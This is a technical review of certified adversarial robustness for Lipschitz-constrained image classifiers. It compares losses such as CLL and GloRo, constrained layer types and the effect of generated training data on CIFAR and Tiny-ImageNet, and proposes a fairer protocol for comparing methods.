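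But this reply changes the claim. The logistic function or softmax is part of the training loss, and Losch and colleagues remove it when they measure CRA. Its width affects which boundary the network learns, but not which boundaries it can represent. The claim that 1/σ is too small then means that the temperature is too high for the distances between the classes.

Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with two classes, each made of a large cluster with 90% of the points and a small one with 10%. At a high temperature, a 1-Lipschitz network draws its boundary as if the small clusters were absent. At a low temperature, a network with the same Lipschitz constraint fits them.

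Even the combined constant does not reliably measure smoothness across different losses. The table lists results, in percent, for the 8C2F architecture on Tiny-ImageNet. Both GloRo networks used the TRADES version of the loss.

| Training | Combined constant | Clean | CRA 36/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloRo, as published | 12.5 | 35.5 | 22.4 |
| GloRo, reproduced | 3.9 | 39.5 | 23.9 |
| CLL, ε = 1.0, p = 0.025 | 4.4 | 33.5 | 25.3 |
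| CLL, ε = 0.5, p = 0.01 | 10.6 | 39.8 | 25.9 |

The reproduced GloRo network has a smaller constant than the published one, but higher clean accuracy and CRA. Its constant is close to that of the CLL network with ε = 1.0, yet their clean accuracies differ by six points. Differences in training and image preprocessing may explain part of this. The constant is more informative when the loss and data preparation stay the same.

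### CLL on networks with hard constraints

Losch and colleagues applied CLL to SOC, CPL and SLL, which already have 1-Lipschitz layers. This tests the over-smoothing argument more directly. Each table cell gives the value with the original loss, then the value with CLL. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Network | Combined constant | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
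| CIFAR-10 | SOC, 20 layers | 5.6 → 14.7 | 76.3 → 77.4 | 62.6 → 64.2 | 36.0 → 36.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL, 85 layers | 1.4 → 11.8 | 78.5 → 78.8 | 64.4 → 65.9 | 33.0 → 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL, 85 layers | 6.7 → 10.6 | 73.3 → 73.0 | 65.8 → 65.5 | 51.3 → 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SOC, 20 layers | 6.5 → 9.2 | 47.8 → 48.2 | 34.8 → 35.1 | 15.8 → 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CPL, 85 layers | 1.6 → 7.6 | 47.8 → 47.9 | 33.4 → 36.3 | 12.6 → 21.5 |
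| CIFAR-100 | SLL, 85 layers | 6.0 → 6.5 | 46.5 → 46.9 | 36.5 → 36.6 | 23.3 → 23.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SOC, 20 layers | 6.4 → 11.6 | 31.7 → 32.6 | 21.0 → 26.0 | 7.5 → 15.5 |

CPL gains 5.1 points at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8.9 points on CIFAR-100. SLL gains almost nothing on either dataset. The difference probably comes from the original losses, because SLL already used the AOL loss with its adjustable offset and temperature. Losch and colleagues give the same explanation. So CPL's layers were not what limited its certified accuracy, and a suitable offset and temperature might have produced much of the gain without CLL.

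The pattern across radii also casts doubt on smoothness as the main problem. A less smooth boundary should improve clean accuracy and CRA at small radii the most. But on CIFAR-100, CPL gains 0.1 points of clean accuracy, 2.9 points of CRA at 36/255 and 8.9 points at 108/255. A margin offset produces this pattern, whereas a lower temperature on its own tends to reduce CRA at large radii. The gain doesn't grow with the increase in the constant either. For SOC, the constant rises 2.6-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.4-fold on CIFAR-100, but the CRA gain at 108/255 is larger on CIFAR-100.

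Two choices in the experiment limit these inferences. Losch and colleagues adjusted ε and p so that CLL would match or exceed each baseline's clean accuracy. This can hide an improvement in fit that they traded for larger margins. They also replaced the normalised last layer with an unconstrained one, which they found slightly better, so the two models compared in each cell differ in more than their loss.

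For soft constraints, tighter Lipschitz bounds could also explain higher CRA. Replacing GloRo with CLL raised tightness from 71% to 80% on the 4C3F network for CIFAR-10. If the boundary and the margins relative to the true Lipschitz constant had stayed the same, this alone would have increased the certified radii by about 13%. When the same network was tested at the radius used in training, CLL gave a relative gain in CRA of at least 3% over GloRo at every training radius from 0.15 to 1.25. CLL also had both the larger combined constant and the tighter bound at every radius, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

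Most of the gains stated in the paper match its tables, but a few do not:

- For SOC on Tiny-ImageNet, the stated CRA gain at 36/255 is 3.5 points. The table gives 5.0 points over the 20-layer baseline and 4.5 over the better 10-layer baseline.
- The stated clean accuracy gain for that network, 0.5 points, uses the 10-layer baseline. Compared with the same 20-layer architecture, it is 0.9 points.
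- On CIFAR-10, the 4C3F network supposedly gains 0.2 points of clean accuracy over GloRo. The nine runs in the supplement average 77.3%, which would be a loss of 0.1 points.
- The text says that CLL nearly doubles the combined constant on Tiny-ImageNet, from 3.9 to 7.3, but the table lists 10.6, an increase by a factor of 2.7.

The corrections slightly strengthen the result for SOC and remove the small gain in clean accuracy for 4C3F.

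One of the strongest results in the paper comes from a fairly small constant. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 8C2F network with 4.3 million parameters and a combined constant of 4.4 has 33.5% clean accuracy and 13.8% CRA at 108/255. An LBDN network with sandwich layers and 39 million parameters has 33.4% and 13.4%. The slack is higher here than in the paper's other 8C2F setting, since p is 0.025 rather than 0.01, although Losch and colleagues describe it as lower.

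### What constrained networks can represent

A 1-Lipschitz function cannot approximate x² over a wide interval, because the slope of x² exceeds 1. This limits regression, where the output values matter. Classification depends only on which score is highest, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the constraint excludes very little in that setting. If the two classes are closed sets in a bounded input space, some 1-Lipschitz function has the right sign on every input and a slope of 1 almost everywhere. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate the signed distance to a Koch snowflake after four construction steps, each of which adds finer corners to the curve.

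Even if a function exists, a particular architecture may not be able to represent it. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2019) that networks with GroupSort activations and suitable weight constraints can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired. As Béthune and colleagues state the constraints, each row of the first weight matrix has Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of the later matrices sum to at most 1.

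Under these conditions, every unit is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input. First-layer units are 1-Lipschitz because their weight vectors have length at most 1. Each later unit adds up 1-Lipschitz functions using weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and sorting the units' outputs cannot increase their largest Lipschitz constant.

The theorem also gives zero classification error when the classes are at least ε apart. In that case, the half-difference of distances used for two moons has an absolute value of at least ε/2 on every input. A network that differs from this function by less than ε/2 everywhere therefore always has the correct sign.

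Networks with orthogonal layers usually perform better in practice, but they do not generally satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the universal approximation result does not automatically apply to them. For example, the rotation with first row (0.894, 0.447) is orthogonal, but the entries of that row sum to 1.341.

In the earlier example of |x|, ReLU halved the slope and the margin. But it does not rule out particular decision boundaries, since rescaling can give any ordinary ReLU network a product bound of 1, although its certified radii may be almost zero. A better activation or orthogonal weights therefore mainly help preserve margins and avoid gradient attenuation.

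ReLU can do better in a residual layer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the same kind as CPL,

Φ(x) = x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and τ between 0 and 2.

With τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer computes MaxMin exactly, although its only activation is ReLU. For the input (0.2, 0.5), Wx = 0.3/√2, so the layer subtracts (−0.3, 0.3) and outputs (0.5, 0.2). If the first number is already the larger one, ReLU returns zero and the input doesn't change.

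Maxima and minima are enough to approximate any 1-Lipschitz target on a closed and bounded set, provided that the available functions can match the target at any two inputs. For a fixed input x and each other input y, some available function matches the target at both, so it stays below the target plus a small tolerance near y. The minimum of finitely many such functions, for different y, stays below that limit everywhere and still matches the target at x. The maximum of finitely many of these minima, for different x, also stays above the target minus the tolerance, so it is close to the target everywhere.

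Murari and colleagues use this to prove that their residual networks, given unlimited width and depth, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. They also show that the networks can exactly represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces. The proof requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not separately limit the norm of the first linear map. The theorem therefore does not cover practical versions, which limit that norm to 1.

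Their second theorem uses constraints that software can enforce and a fixed width of d + 3 for inputs of dimension d, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The network keeps a copy of the input and computes the linear pieces one after another, using the three extra units for comparisons and a running maximum. It needs additional linear maps between the residual layers, and these may stretch some vectors even though the whole network remains 1-Lipschitz.

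The required depth grows with the number of pieces and has no fixed limit. The theorems also do not guarantee that training finds the right weights. For several outputs, as in a classifier with ten scores, Murari and colleagues prove that their networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz target, but the approximating network need not be 1-Lipschitz. A limited network may therefore still be too smooth for a difficult dataset, but the cause would be its architecture or training, not K = 1.

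### Changing L while the network stays the same

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the constant more cleanly than a comparison between different methods can. A temperature of t is equivalent to a Lipschitz constant 1/t times as large, so they omit the temperature and vary the network's Lipschitz bound L instead. Their network is a version of ResNet-18 with 18 scaled orthogonal layers, each with norm L^(1/18), or about 1.21 for L = 32.

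The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in percent and averaged over three runs, for several fixed values of L. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a perturbation size of 0.5.

| L | Equivalent temperature at L = 1 | Clean | CRA 36/255 | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
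| 32 | 1/32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 1/128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improves clean accuracy by 15.0 points and CRA by 6.2 points. The smaller constant is worse on both measures, which is good evidence for over-smoothing as Losch and colleagues describe it. But the same network with L = 1 and a temperature of 1/4 should give similar results, so the experiment does not show that 1-Lipschitz networks are too smooth. Beyond L = 4, the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and CRA returns, and at L = 128 almost no predictions can be certified at this radius.

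LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) chooses L automatically to get calibrated predictions, meaning that about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence should be correct. (In CLL, calibration refers instead to the width of the loss.) At L = 1, the network was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 40% but 63% accuracy on the test images. At L = 128, it was overconfident.

After each epoch, LiST takes a held-out tenth of the training images and finds the temperature T that would minimise the cross-entropy on them. It then sets

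new L = old L / T.

If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and L decreases. For example, T = 1.25 would reduce L from 40 to 32. If the network is underconfident, L increases. On CIFAR-10, runs starting with L at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 all converged to about 34.7 after around 2,200 epochs, with final values within 3% of each other.

Chiron and colleagues prove that a calibrated L exists if trained networks change continuously with L, are underconfident at some small L, and are overconfident at some larger L. Under these conditions, T equals 1 at some L between the two. Training does not guarantee this continuity, and the proof does not rule out more than one calibrated L.

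The scale influences which boundary a network learns only during training, so rescaling a finished network does not have the same effect as training with a different L. The network trained at L = 1 was best calibrated when its scores were multiplied by only about 1.85, whereas the best L in training was about 32.

With the calibrated L, LiST had 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% CRA at 36/255 on CIFAR-10. With a margin offset of 3 in the loss, it had 76.9% and 63.1%, and its calibration remained good. The offset can therefore recover certified accuracy that calibration alone does not provide, and Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated L need not maximise CRA. However, their figures are not entirely consistent, because a second table lists a CRA of only 25.8% for LiST with the same L and no offset. This differs from 34.5% by far more than the standard deviation of 1.8 points reported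 for the three runs.

The calibrated L also depends on the amount of data. It fell from 34.7 with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to 15.7 with 10,000 and 5.2 with 1,000. The network trained on 10,000 images had lower clean accuracy than the one trained on all 50,000 (77.4% against 86.9%) but higher CRA (37.6% against 25.8%). How much smoothness is too much therefore depends on the network, the training data and the radius of interest.

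## Comparing methods fairly when each has its own dial

A row in a results table describes one network trained with one setting of its loss, and another setting can give very different figures. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, designed a single architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one loss and a CRA of 61.7% at 36/255 with another. When a paper compares two methods using one row for each, the higher score may come from the method itself or from a setting that happens to suit the radius in the table.

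### Dominance and trade-off fronts

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The measures here are clean accuracy and CRA at three radii. The table lists published CIFAR-100 results, in percent, for six networks with hard constraints, as collected by Hu, Leino and colleagues in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024).

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
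| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cayley | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| AOL | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| LBDN | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| SLL | 46.5 | 36.5 | 29.0 | 23.3 |
| CPL | 47.8 | 33.4 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| SOC | 47.8 | 34.8 | 23.7 | 15.8 |

SLL dominates Cayley, AOL and LBDN, and SOC dominates Cayley and CPL. Neither SLL nor SOC dominates the other, because SOC has higher clean accuracy and SLL has higher CRA.

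These results rank six networks, not six kinds of layer, because the order can also depend on the training loss. When Losch and colleagues changed the loss to CLL for the CPL architecture, the resulting network dominated the SOC network in the table, reversing their original order.

Comparing methods requires the Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy for each. To find a method's front, one trains networks with many settings of its loss and discards every network that another dominates. Method A beats method B over the range tested if every network on B's front is dominated by some network on A's. If the fronts cross, the better method depends on how much clean accuracy the user needs.

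Drawing one curve per radius is easier than drawing a front with four measures. Each curve shows the highest CRA a method reaches for each minimum level of clean accuracy. Points on different curves may come from different networks, so readers can't treat a value from each as the results of a single network.

In a comparison with randomized smoothing by Hu and colleagues, their own CIFAR-10 row and most of the smoothing rows combine results from several networks. Their row lists CRAs of 69.5%, 52.2%, 41.7% and 35.1% at radii of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but the clean accuracy also changes with the radius, from 87.0% to 74.3%, 70.0% and 68.1%. At radius 1, their CRA is close to the 35.5% of DDS, a smoothing method from 2022, but DDS has 81.5% clean accuracy, 13 points more. DDS is ahead on both measures at all four radii, although its guarantee holds only with high probability.

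### Matching clean accuracy

For each baseline, Losch and colleagues adjust CLL's ε and p until CLL's clean accuracy equals or exceeds the baseline's, and then they compare CRA. The CLL figures are averages over nine random seeds. This comparison tests only one point on each curve, but it ensures that any gain in CRA over the baseline doesn't come from giving up clean accuracy.

The next table compares CLL with GloRo on two architectures, in percent. For CLL on 4C3F, the clean accuracy is the average of the nine runs in the supplement.

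| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | GloRo | 77.4 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | CLL | 77.3 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 29.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F | GloRo with TRADES | 39.5 | 23.9 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F | CLL | 39.8 | 25.9 | 16.5 | 10.7 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, each of the nine CLL runs dominates the GloRo network. On CIFAR-10, neither dominates because GloRo's clean accuracy is 0.1 points higher, but that difference is too small to matter. In the earlier test of CLL's offset, giving up 1.1 points of clean accuracy raised CRA at 36/255 by 0.6 points. At that rate, giving up 0.1 points would raise CRA by about 0.05 points, whereas CLL's lead is 1.8 points.

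Losch and colleagues reran both GloRo networks in the table with their own code. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rerun has 4.0 points more clean accuracy and 1.5 points more CRA at 36/255 than the published network. If they had copied the published figures, CLL would have appeared to gain 4.3 points of clean accuracy and 3.5 points of CRA over GloRo.

They did copy them for 6C2F, another CIFAR-10 architecture, where CLL leads GloRo by 2.9 points at 36/255, compared with 1.8 points over the rerun on 4C3F. Some of the difference between the two leads may come from the architecture.

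The baselines also had less tuning. The supplement lists one training radius for GloRo, 0.15, on both datasets, whereas CLL had a grid of 25 settings on 8C2F alone. CLL's multiclass loss, as printed, also has a target radius of 0.30 on CIFAR-10, twice GloRo's. CLL's lead on CIFAR-10 grows from 1.8 points at the smallest test radius to 4.3 at the largest, as tends to happen with a larger target radius. GloRo might recover part of the gap at 108/255 with a larger ε, but it would lose some clean accuracy. The earlier comparison of the two losses at several training radii doesn't show whether it would, because Losch and colleagues didn't match clean accuracy there.

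SOC had no published results on Tiny-ImageNet, so Losch and colleagues trained it themselves. They tried four values of the certificate regularisation weight γ, from 0.05 to 0.4, on a 10-layer network. Clean accuracy stayed between 32.0% and 32.2%, and CRA between 21.1% and 21.5%. Because γ has almost no effect in this range, the search is weak evidence of the best that SOC can do. The supplement mentions no search over SOC's temperature.

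The supplement also doesn't describe a held-out split for choosing ε and p. The baselines' clean accuracies are test results, so matching them probably meant looking at CLL's test results too. Averaging over nine seeds removes most of the randomness of a single run, but it can't correct for settings that happen to suit these test images.

### Seven kinds of layer under one loss

One can use the same loss for every method instead of tuning it for each. Prach, Brau and colleagues did this in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* for AOL, BCOP, Cayley, CPL, LOT, SLL and SOC layers. They put each layer into the same convolutional architecture with MaxMin activations, in four sizes from 1.5 to 100 million parameters. They trained each network for the same length of time on one A100 processor (2, 10 or 24 hours), so networks with slower layers completed fewer epochs.

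The researchers used the AOL loss with a temperature of 1/4 and an offset of 2√2 · 36/255 = 0.399. This offset is twice the margin that the certificate needs at 36/255, because they expected the extra margin to help on new images. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they tuned learning rate and weight decay by making 16 training runs with random values and choosing the pair with the highest CRA at 36/255 on a held-out tenth of the training images.

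For each layer, the table shows the highest CRA at 36/255, in percent, that any model size reached after 24 hours. The clean accuracy is from the same CIFAR-10 network as the CRA beside it. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 CRA | CIFAR-100 CRA | Tiny-ImageNet CRA | Imagenette CRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
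| SOC | 76.9 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 76.8 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 76.6 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 75.3 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 73.7 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 74.6 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 74.2 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

SOC ranks first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LOT on Tiny-ImageNet, and CPL on Imagenette. Some published rankings change under these conditions. In the published CIFAR-10 results for the largest networks, SLL has a certified accuracy of 65.8% at 36/255 and CPL has 64.4%, but here CPL leads by 2.4 points.

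Prach and colleagues also measured speed and memory. CPL trained only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, and SOC about three times slower. The largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 GB of memory. Overall, they recommend CPL in general, SOC when there is plenty of computing power, and AOL or BCOP when predictions have to be fast. Medium-sized networks usually did better than large ones, which completed fewer epochs in the same time.

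The equal time budgets also allowed the researchers to test some explanations for the ranking. The number of epochs does not decide it, because SOC and LOT are among the best even though they are slow and complete fewer epochs. Shrinking signals do not seem to be the main problem either, because orthogonal layers, which avoid shrinking, do not consistently beat AOL, CPL and SLL. The better layers tend to have either a path that passes the input through unchanged, as in CPL, SLL and SOC, or weights that start as the identity, as in AOL and LOT. Prach and colleagues suspect that MaxMin reduces the variation in the signal when it alternates with layers that start far from the identity.

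Using the same loss for every layer simplifies the comparison, but it tests each layer at only one point on its trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and the results table covers only one radius. The shared setting may also suit some layers better than others. A layer that shrinks all the scores has the same effect as a larger offset and temperature, so two networks with the same loss and the same Lipschitz bound of 1 can lie at different points on their trade-offs.

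AOL may be an example. The small AOL network described earlier, trained with a similar offset (0.354) but a temperature of 1/16, did better on both measures than the best AOL network in this comparison. Its architecture and training time also differed, so this doesn't prove that the shared temperature was too high for AOL, but it is a reason to vary the temperature before ranking the layers.

Brau and colleagues decline to rank the layers at all, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and radius.

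### What capacity, orthogonal layers and generated data contribute

Hu and colleagues looked for the best combination of known and new techniques. They started from a LiResNet with 12 residual convolution blocks, which already used a soft constraint and generated images in training. The table shows CRA at 36/255, in percent, after each change they kept.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
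| LiResNet as published | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Add eight dense layers near the end | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Orthogonalise the layers that flatten the image | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| Make the eight dense layers orthogonal as well | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Use better generated images, and more of them | 78.1 | 50.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the extra capacity of the dense layers accounts for 3.4 of the 8.1 points. Using sixteen dense layers instead of eight added only 0.3 points. Layers that mix information between distant parts of the image changed CRA by at most 0.3 points in either direction.

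The researchers also raised the largest training radius from 72/255 to 108/255 because they wanted to report results at the larger radius, but the list of changes omits this. Even this comparison therefore changes both the dial and the architecture.

Hu and colleagues use the Cholesky decomposition to make a matrix orthogonal. For an invertible matrix V, the decomposition gives a lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = VVᵀ, and the layer uses W = L⁻¹V. W is orthogonal because WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I. For the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] from the earlier examples, W is [[0.707, 0.707], [−0.707, 0.707]], a rotation by 45°. The eight added layers, which the paper calls CHORD layers, apply this method to I + V instead of V, so they start close to the identity.

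One of Hu and colleagues' ablations is the most direct test of hard against soft constraints in this literature. They kept the backbone, data and training settings the same and changed only how they controlled the dense layers. The convolutions had a soft constraint in every run. All figures are percentages.

| Dense layers | CIFAR-10 clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
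| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft (GloRo) | 86.1 | 77.0 | 52.4 | 60.4 | 48.2 | 27.0 |
| AOL | 85.1 | 75.4 | 50.0 | – | – | – |
| SLL | 85.5 | 75.6 | 52.3 | 61.5 | 48.9 | 27.3 |
| Sandwich | 85.4 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 61.3 | 48.3 | 27.1 |
| Cayley | 86.3 | 77.2 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| Matrix exponential | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 61.7 | 49.8 | 28.8 |
| CHORD | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.5 | 62.1 | 50.1 | 29.0 |

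CHORD dominates the soft layers on both datasets, by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 points on CIFAR-100. But the soft layers beat three hard-constrained layers (AOL, SLL and sandwich) on CIFAR-10, while SLL beats the soft layers on CIFAR-100. So a hard constraint doesn't guarantee a better network, and which constraint works best depends on the construction and the dataset.

The ranking also depends on how long training lasts. On CIFAR-10, the soft layers started slowly and overtook SLL and the sandwich layers only after roughly 300 to 600 epochs. Hu and colleagues explain that the soft layers first have to learn to be nearly orthogonal. A comparison that stopped after 200 epochs would have ranked them below both. Training every method for the same number of epochs also gives some methods more time than others, since one epoch took 32.4 seconds with CHORD, 37.8 with Cayley and 51.2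 with the matrix exponential.

Generated images mattered more than any of these choices. The next table gives CRA at 36/255 for the final network with different mixes of real and generated images in each training batch.

| Real images in each batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| Half | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| One third | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| One quarter | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| None | 75.4 | 47.6 |

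Without generated images, the new network falls slightly below the old LiResNet trained with them. It also loses much of its lead over earlier hard-constrained networks. The best of those on CIFAR-10, SLL, reached 65.8% without generated images. The new network beats that by 12.3 points when trained with generated images and by 3.4 points when trained without them.

The generated images also bring in outside information. Hu and colleagues trained the image generator on the CIFAR images alone, but they used a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images to remove the least convincing fifth of its output. This filter added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

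### Why more data helps so much

Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. They believe Lipschitz networks underfit and use much of their capacity to memorise hard images, and that easier images leave more capacity for learning a robust boundary.

Prach and Lampert disagree that capacity is the bottleneck. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without augmentation and with an offset of √2. A fully connected AOL network reached almost perfect CRA on the training images even at radius 1, so it had enough capacity to fit them, but it did far worse on test images. Other researchers may see underfitting because they train for less time and use augmentation. Prach and Lampert add that much larger datasets would still need larger networks.

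They also measured the effect of data directly by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the amount of computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised CRA at 36/255 by about 5 points. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, CRA followed the same S-shaped curve: flat near chance level, then rising steadily with the logarithm of the dataset size, then flattening towards 100%. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains tailed off. With long training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one had similar CRA, unlike in ordinary training.

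These subsets contained only real images, so more data improves CRA even when the images don't become easier. Easier images may still have raised CRA further in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

A constructed example shows how robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign also gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use the last coordinate alone and make no errors. But a tiny perturbation can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. Because the rule is arbitrary, the labels of combinations it has seen don't help it predict the labels of those it hasn't.

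Prach and Lampert set d to the base-2 logarithm of the number of training examples, rounded up, plus 7. For 50,000 examples, d is 23, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training data cover at most 1.2% of them. Any learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is below 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists for each rule.

CIFAR-10 partly resembles this example, though it is less extreme. Prach and Lampert sorted the directions in image space by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The 16 directions with the most variation hold 72% of the variance but gave only 43% accuracy. When they combined these 16 directions with the weak ones and left out those in between, ordinary training reached 86%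 and robust training only 35%. Ordinary networks can use small signals that a robust network has to ignore.

By the scaling rule of 5 points per doubling, CLL's 1.8-point lead over GloRo on CIFAR-10 equals the effect of about 28% more training images. Augmentation also acts like extra data, so Béthune and colleagues left it out of their experiment on dataset size. Closing the whole gap with data would take far more compute, however. For adversarial training, which gives no certificates, Brau and colleagues cite a forecast that raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74% to about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with more than 10²¹ for the current best network.

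### A fairer protocol

Each method should have the same number of training runs for its search, and the search should include the parameters of its loss. Otherwise, the method with more runs gains an advantage by luck alone. If all the settings are equally good and chance moves each result by a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 25 runs will be about 0.6 points too high on average, and the best of 5 about 0.35. The runs also have to vary parameters that affect the results. For a hard-constrained network, these are usually the offset and the temperature, and for GloRo they are the training radius and the weight λ.

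Researchers should choose settings using held-out training images, as in the comparison by Prach and colleagues. By the scaling rule, holding out a tenth of CIFAR-10 lowers CRA by about 0.8 points, so the final networks should train on all the images once the settings are fixed.

For each radius and each minimum clean accuracy, the researchers would then pick the setting with the highest CRA on the held-out images and plot its test result. This gives one curve per method and radius. At least one radius should be well above the usual 36/255, because the choice of loss often matters most at larger radii.

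Both methods need the same real images, augmentation, generated images, filter and training time. Comparing them after a short and a long training time would show whether one method only learns faster. Matching parameter counts is a poor substitute for matching training time, since one layer can be several times slower than another with the same number of parameters.

Running each method with several seeds shows how much chance affects training, but every run uses the same test images, so more seeds don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of images. If two networks get different results on 10% of 10,000 test images, that choice alone gives the difference between their CRAs a standard error of about 0.3 points.

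Finally, both certificates have to be valid and of the same kind, since using pairwise constants for only one method would favour it. Published code also needs checking, because anyone who reuses a baseline's code also reuses its errors. Hu and colleagues found that the public implementation of SLL produced layers that were not 1-Lipschitz, and they worked out a corrected version after contacting its developers.

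### Testing one published claim

Losch and colleagues claim that CLL on the 8C2F network outperforms LBDN on Tiny-ImageNet. The claim matters because 8C2F has a soft constraint and 4.3 million parameters, while the LBDN network has a hard constraint and 39 million.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8C2F with CLL | 33.5 | 25.3 | 19.0 | 13.8 |
| LBDN | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |

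Averaged over its nine runs, CLL dominates LBDN. All nine runs have higher CRA than LBDN at 36/255 and 72/255, and six of them dominate it. The other three have lower clean accuracy, and one of these also has lower CRA at 108/255. Different seeds are therefore unlikely to remove the lead at the two smaller radii, though the 0.6-point lead at 36/255 is only about twice the standard error in the example above.

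The comparison meets few of the other requirements. The LBDN row is a published result for a single setting, not a rerun. Losch and colleagues chose CLL's ε and p to target that row. LBDN used the AOL loss, and nobody adjusted the loss's offset and temperature to match CLL. The two networks also differ in architecture and training procedure, and the paper doesn't compare their training times.

The figures show only that a small network with a soft constraint can match the published accuracy of a hard-constrained network with nine times as many parameters, so neither the hard constraint nor the larger size is necessary for results at this level. They don't show that CLL is a better loss than LBDN's, or that soft constraints are better than hard ones. Testing the first claim would require training both architectures with both losses and giving each of the four combinations the same search.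 The dense-layer experiment by Hu and colleagues is better evidence on the second claim, and in that experiment the best hard constraint was ahead by 1 to 2 points.
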